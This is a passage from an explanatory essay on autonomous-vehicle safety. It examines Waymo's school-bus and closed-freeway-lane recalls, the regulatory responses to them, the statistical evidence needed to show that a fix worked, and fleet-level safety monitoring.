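When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a folding stop sign on its left side. Drivers must wait until the bus retracts the arm. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of such a bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In the document opening the investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA wrote that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had likely happened before.

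Waymo's engineers found a cause that month. The company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a conflict between the rule to wait for school buses and the rule to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the school bus, and the car drove on. Waymo uses learned components for prediction, but the filing does not state whether one of them was at fault.

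Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault but no collisions.

The Austin school district had meanwhile documented 19 violations. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. The district wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to GovTech, and asked the company to stop driving while children travel to and from school. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at those times and whether it planned a recall.

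On 12 January 2026, after the correction, another Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus for a different reason. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on.

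NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars on 6 November 2026 to assess whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, a Reuters report in Claims Journal, 2026). The total number of incidents is confidential (*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, Bot Mutiny, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. A query is a request for information, and NHTSA has not concluded that the correction failed.

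The claim that most incidents came after the fix is also weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the corrected software and its successors have been on the road for almost a year. If there were 15 incidents in those nine weeks and 25 in the 36 school weeks that followed, most incidents would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell from 1.7 to 0.7. To tell whether the correction worked, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered in each period.

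### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The table combines data from NHTSA's report on Waymo's first freeway recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), with figures for the autumn from a later recall, as reported in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
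|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has changed its procedures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, files a recall and updates the software by 29 June |
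| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | – |
| 9 November | Three more incidents | California bars Waymo from freeways on 11 November |

The June update made the car better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made the car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving from 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them, citing the repeated incursions into zones with workers and equipment. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections, according to *No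 Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026). Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and paused freeway driving in its other markets too.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. It had no permanent remedy by the end of the month, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. The other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car was obeying an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Waymo had already completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

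### Why such simple rules are hard to write down

One sentence is enough to teach a learner driver to stop for a school bus, but for a program somebody has to define when a bus counts as stopped for children. Even then, the car may not see the evidence. The Atlanta car approached from the right side of the bus, so the bus probably blocked its view of the stop arm, and the red lights face forwards and backwards, not sideways.

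The rule also varies by state. The car in the January incident was travelling towards the bus on a road with two lanes in each direction and no median. Texas law requires oncoming drivers to stop on such a road, but California's vehicle code exempts them if the road has at least two lanes each way, so the same manoeuvre would have been legal in San Francisco.

A closed lane can be hard to recognise because cones mark its edge without blocking it. American guidance allows about 40 metres between cones along a road with a 65 mph limit, enough to drive through. A car at that speed (105 km/h) covers 29 metres per second. If it recognises the closure from 100 metres away, it has 3.4 seconds to change lanes. It can't stop comfortably in that distance, because braking at 3 m/s² would take 141 metres. The stationary car in Austin had time to wait for a human's answer, but on a freeway the answer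 would usually come too late.

"Never enter a closed lane" would not be a safe specification either. If a lorry swerves towards the car, the closed lane may be the best place to go, provided nobody is working in it. Waymo's software did weigh the closure against other hazards, and the company partly attributes the May incidents to the software giving those hazards too much weight. In both recalls, the rules were sensible on their own, but the priority between them was wrong in some situations.

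Police officers can also create rules on the spot. In a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them, without any sign instructing drivers to slow down. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes being confused by his first traffic break but slowing down because overtaking a swerving police car was obviously a bad idea. Hand signals raise further questions, such as how long an instruction stays valid once the officer is out of sight, and whether the car should obey someone who is not an officer.

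California's new rules let emergency officials remove some of the ambiguity. They can send a company an electronic boundary, and its cars must leave or avoid the area within two minutes (California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Coordinates then define the closed area, and a program can check them as easily as the runway edge in the taxiing example. This would not help with a sudden traffic break, because a car on a freeway covers about 3.5 kilometres in two minutes.

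### What would show that a fix worked

Waymo validated the November 2025 update before installing it, but the filing does not describe the tests. A sensible start would be to replay the recorded violations with the new software, then vary the angle of approach, the number of lanes, the light and the behaviour of other cars. The tests also need to include situations where the car should move, such as when a parked school bus has its lights off or a city bus is trying to pull out. Otherwise, a car that stopped for every bus and never started again would pass.

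Replaying recordings mainly tests for causes that the developers already know. In January, the car correctly decided to stop but received a wrong answer from a human, so replaying the autumn's recordings would not have revealed the problem. The developers therefore also have to count violations on the road, whatever their cause.

Suppose that before the fix a car wrongly drove on in 1 of every 500 encounters with a stopped school bus, and that the fleet has 1,000 such encounters a week. That gives two violations a week, roughly in line with the 12 citations that Waymo reported over seven weeks. The 3/n bound from the previous section then gives the number of encounters needed to support a claimed improvement with 95% confidence:

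| Claimed reduction | New rate to be shown | Encounters needed with no violation | Encounters needed with one violation | School weeks with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 23,700 | 15 |
| 99% | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 237,000 | 150 |

Waymo filed its recall 23 days after completing the update. On these assumptions, even a record of no violations in those 23 days would have shown little more than a halving of the rate. A fix that reduced violations by exactly 90% would probably still fail the test, because the chance of 15,000 encounters without a violation would be only 5%. For an 80% chance of passing, the true rate would have to be about 1 violation in 67,000 encounters.

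The encounters also have to be varied, because 15,000 of them at the same 300 bus stops would be weak evidence for a new city. A new release may also interrupt the count, as with Li Auto's network. The two releases named in the recall are 11 weeks apart, and supporting the 90% claim takes 15 weeks.

The car's own logs are also not enough to count violations, because they may omit an encounter with a school bus that the software did not recognise. Austin's buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm, so the school district could find violations that Waymo's software had missed. Comparing the two sets of records would also give an estimate of how many violations both had missed, using the method SMIRK's reviewers used to estimate undiscovered problems in their requirements.

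Finding new errors elsewhere needs a different test, because nobody knows where to look. The school bus fault was a side effect of a change to prediction. Developers can run the old and new software on the same large sample of ordinary recordings and have people review the moments where the two would act differently. They can then install the update on part of the fleet and compare its needless stops, hard braking and rear-end collisions with those in the rest of the fleet. Waymo rolled out the November update in stages over 12 days, long enough to notice a common new fault but not a rare one.

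Waymo will find it harder to collect evidence about freeway driving, because the California restriction applies to its driverless testing permit as well as its commercial one (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026)). It will have to rely on simulation, test tracks and cars with a human driver, or on freeways in other states.

### Monitoring a whole fleet

The monitors in the taxiing section check one vehicle and trigger a fallback within seconds. Fleet monitoring compares many vehicles over weeks, and its purpose is to find out whether the safety case is still true. UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products mentioned in the rail section, uses safety performance indicators for this. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the evidence no longer supports the claim, and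 the developers have to change the system or the argument. These are illustrative examples for a robotaxi:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The car waits until the bus has retracted its stop arm | Violations per encounter, including those found by bus cameras | 1 in 5,000 |
| Remote assistants identify school buses correctly | Answers that a second reviewer overturns | 1 in 1,000 |
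| The car keeps out of closed lanes | Entries per planned closure on the route | 1 in 10,000 |
| The car does not block traffic without a reason | Needless stops in a live lane per million miles | 1 |

Unlike a crash rate, an indicator can reveal a false claim before anyone gets hurt. If Waymo had been reviewing a sample of its assistants' answers, it might have found that they sometimes misjudged school buses, and found this before a car acted on a wrong answer. The safety case would then need a new argument, perhaps based on a rule that the car stays put whenever its own cameras show an extended stop arm. As with SMIRK, the thresholds for the indicators may be hard to justify.

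Waymo has an internal process like this. Its monitoring picked up a school bus violation on 22 September 2025 that had not led to a citation, and a committee met the day after the freeway incidents of 18 May. The committee could stop freeway driving immediately, before anyone knew the cause. The process was weaker at deciding when to resume, since cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

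Regulators depend on what companies have to report, and a federal order requires them to report certain crashes. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The order does not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, which helps explain why NHTSA first heard of the Atlanta incident from the media. According to Sierra Daily News, California's April 2026 rules require companies to report more data and let police cite them for their cars' traffic violations.

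### When stopping is the hazard

The taxiing aircraft and the freight train can stop when in doubt because air traffic control or railway signals keep other vehicles away, but a car on a freeway has no such protection.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports on two crashes from October 2025 that the website Electrek had matched to Tesla's filings with the US regulator. In Florida, a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 at about 9.25 pm, and a lorry knocked it into a second lorry. In Arizona, another Model 3 stopped on a freeway in Mesa just after 3 am, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. The filings for both crashes list a driver-assistance system as verified to be engaged and the car's speed as zero.

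The public versions of the filings do not give the reason the cars stopped. Tesla had the description of each crash, the software version and the field on the system's operating area redacted as confidential business information. The system may have braked for something that was not there or stopped deliberately because the driver did not respond, but a mechanical fault or the driver may also have caused the stop. The fact that the system was engaged therefore does not prove that it caused the stop, and the rate of such stops cannot be calculated from these two crashes. The crashes do show that a stationary car in a live lane is dangerous, whatever the cause.

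A lorry driver travelling at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 128 metres to stop. At night, the driver must recognise from at least that distance that the lights ahead belong to a stationary car. A safer fallback is for the car to keep going slowly with its hazard lights on and pull onto the shoulder. But that may require several lane changes, which would depend on the same perception system whose unreliability triggered the fallback.

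This limits how Waymo can correct the closed-lane problem. If the software stopped the car whenever it saw cones it could not interpret, it would enter fewer construction zones but leave more cars standing in traffic. The June update made the car slow down instead, which is a reasonable compromise, although a slow car on a fast road is also at risk of being hit from behind. A safety case has to treat the fallback as a manoeuvre with its own operational design domain, and state on which roads the car may stop in its lane.

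### Crash rates or broken rules

Waymo and its defenders judge the cars by how often people get hurt. Rivers cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. When Waymo announced the school bus recall in December 2025, it also claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025)). Both figures come from the company and depend on how it matched its roads and types of crash to those of human drivers. But if they are even roughly right, taking the cars off the road would push passengers towards drivers who injure more people. The January incident gives this view some support, because the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and five of the six vehicles that passed it had human drivers.

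School officials and the DMV judge the cars by whether they obey a rule that everyone knows. This rule protects children and road workers, who step into the road because they expect traffic to stay out. Fewer collisions at intersections don't protect them. A person who drove past 19 stopped school buses would probably lose their licence, even if they had caused few crashes.

The fairness of that comparison depends on whether the fleet counts as one driver or many. Two million miles a week is about as much as 8,000 average Americans drive, and 19 violations among that many people over a few months would not be surprising. But unlike those people, Waymo's cars all run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake for the same reason and will repeat it until the company corrects the fault.

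Crash rates also cannot show how dangerous the violations are. Two violations a week would add up to about 80 in a school year. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a child, a collision would happen about once in 125 years, but if the chance were 1 in 100, one would happen about every 15 months. When Waymo filed the recall, it could point to several months without a collision, which is consistent with either chance.

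A good average safety record is a strong reason to let the cars keep driving on ordinary streets, which California allowed, but a much weaker reason to accept repeated violations after a correction. The record describes past releases, and it applies to the next one only if the company can change the software without introducing new faults and can tell whether its corrections work. The August 2025 release added a dangerous fault to cars with a good record, and the cars entered closed lanes at least 11 more times after the update meant to keep them out.
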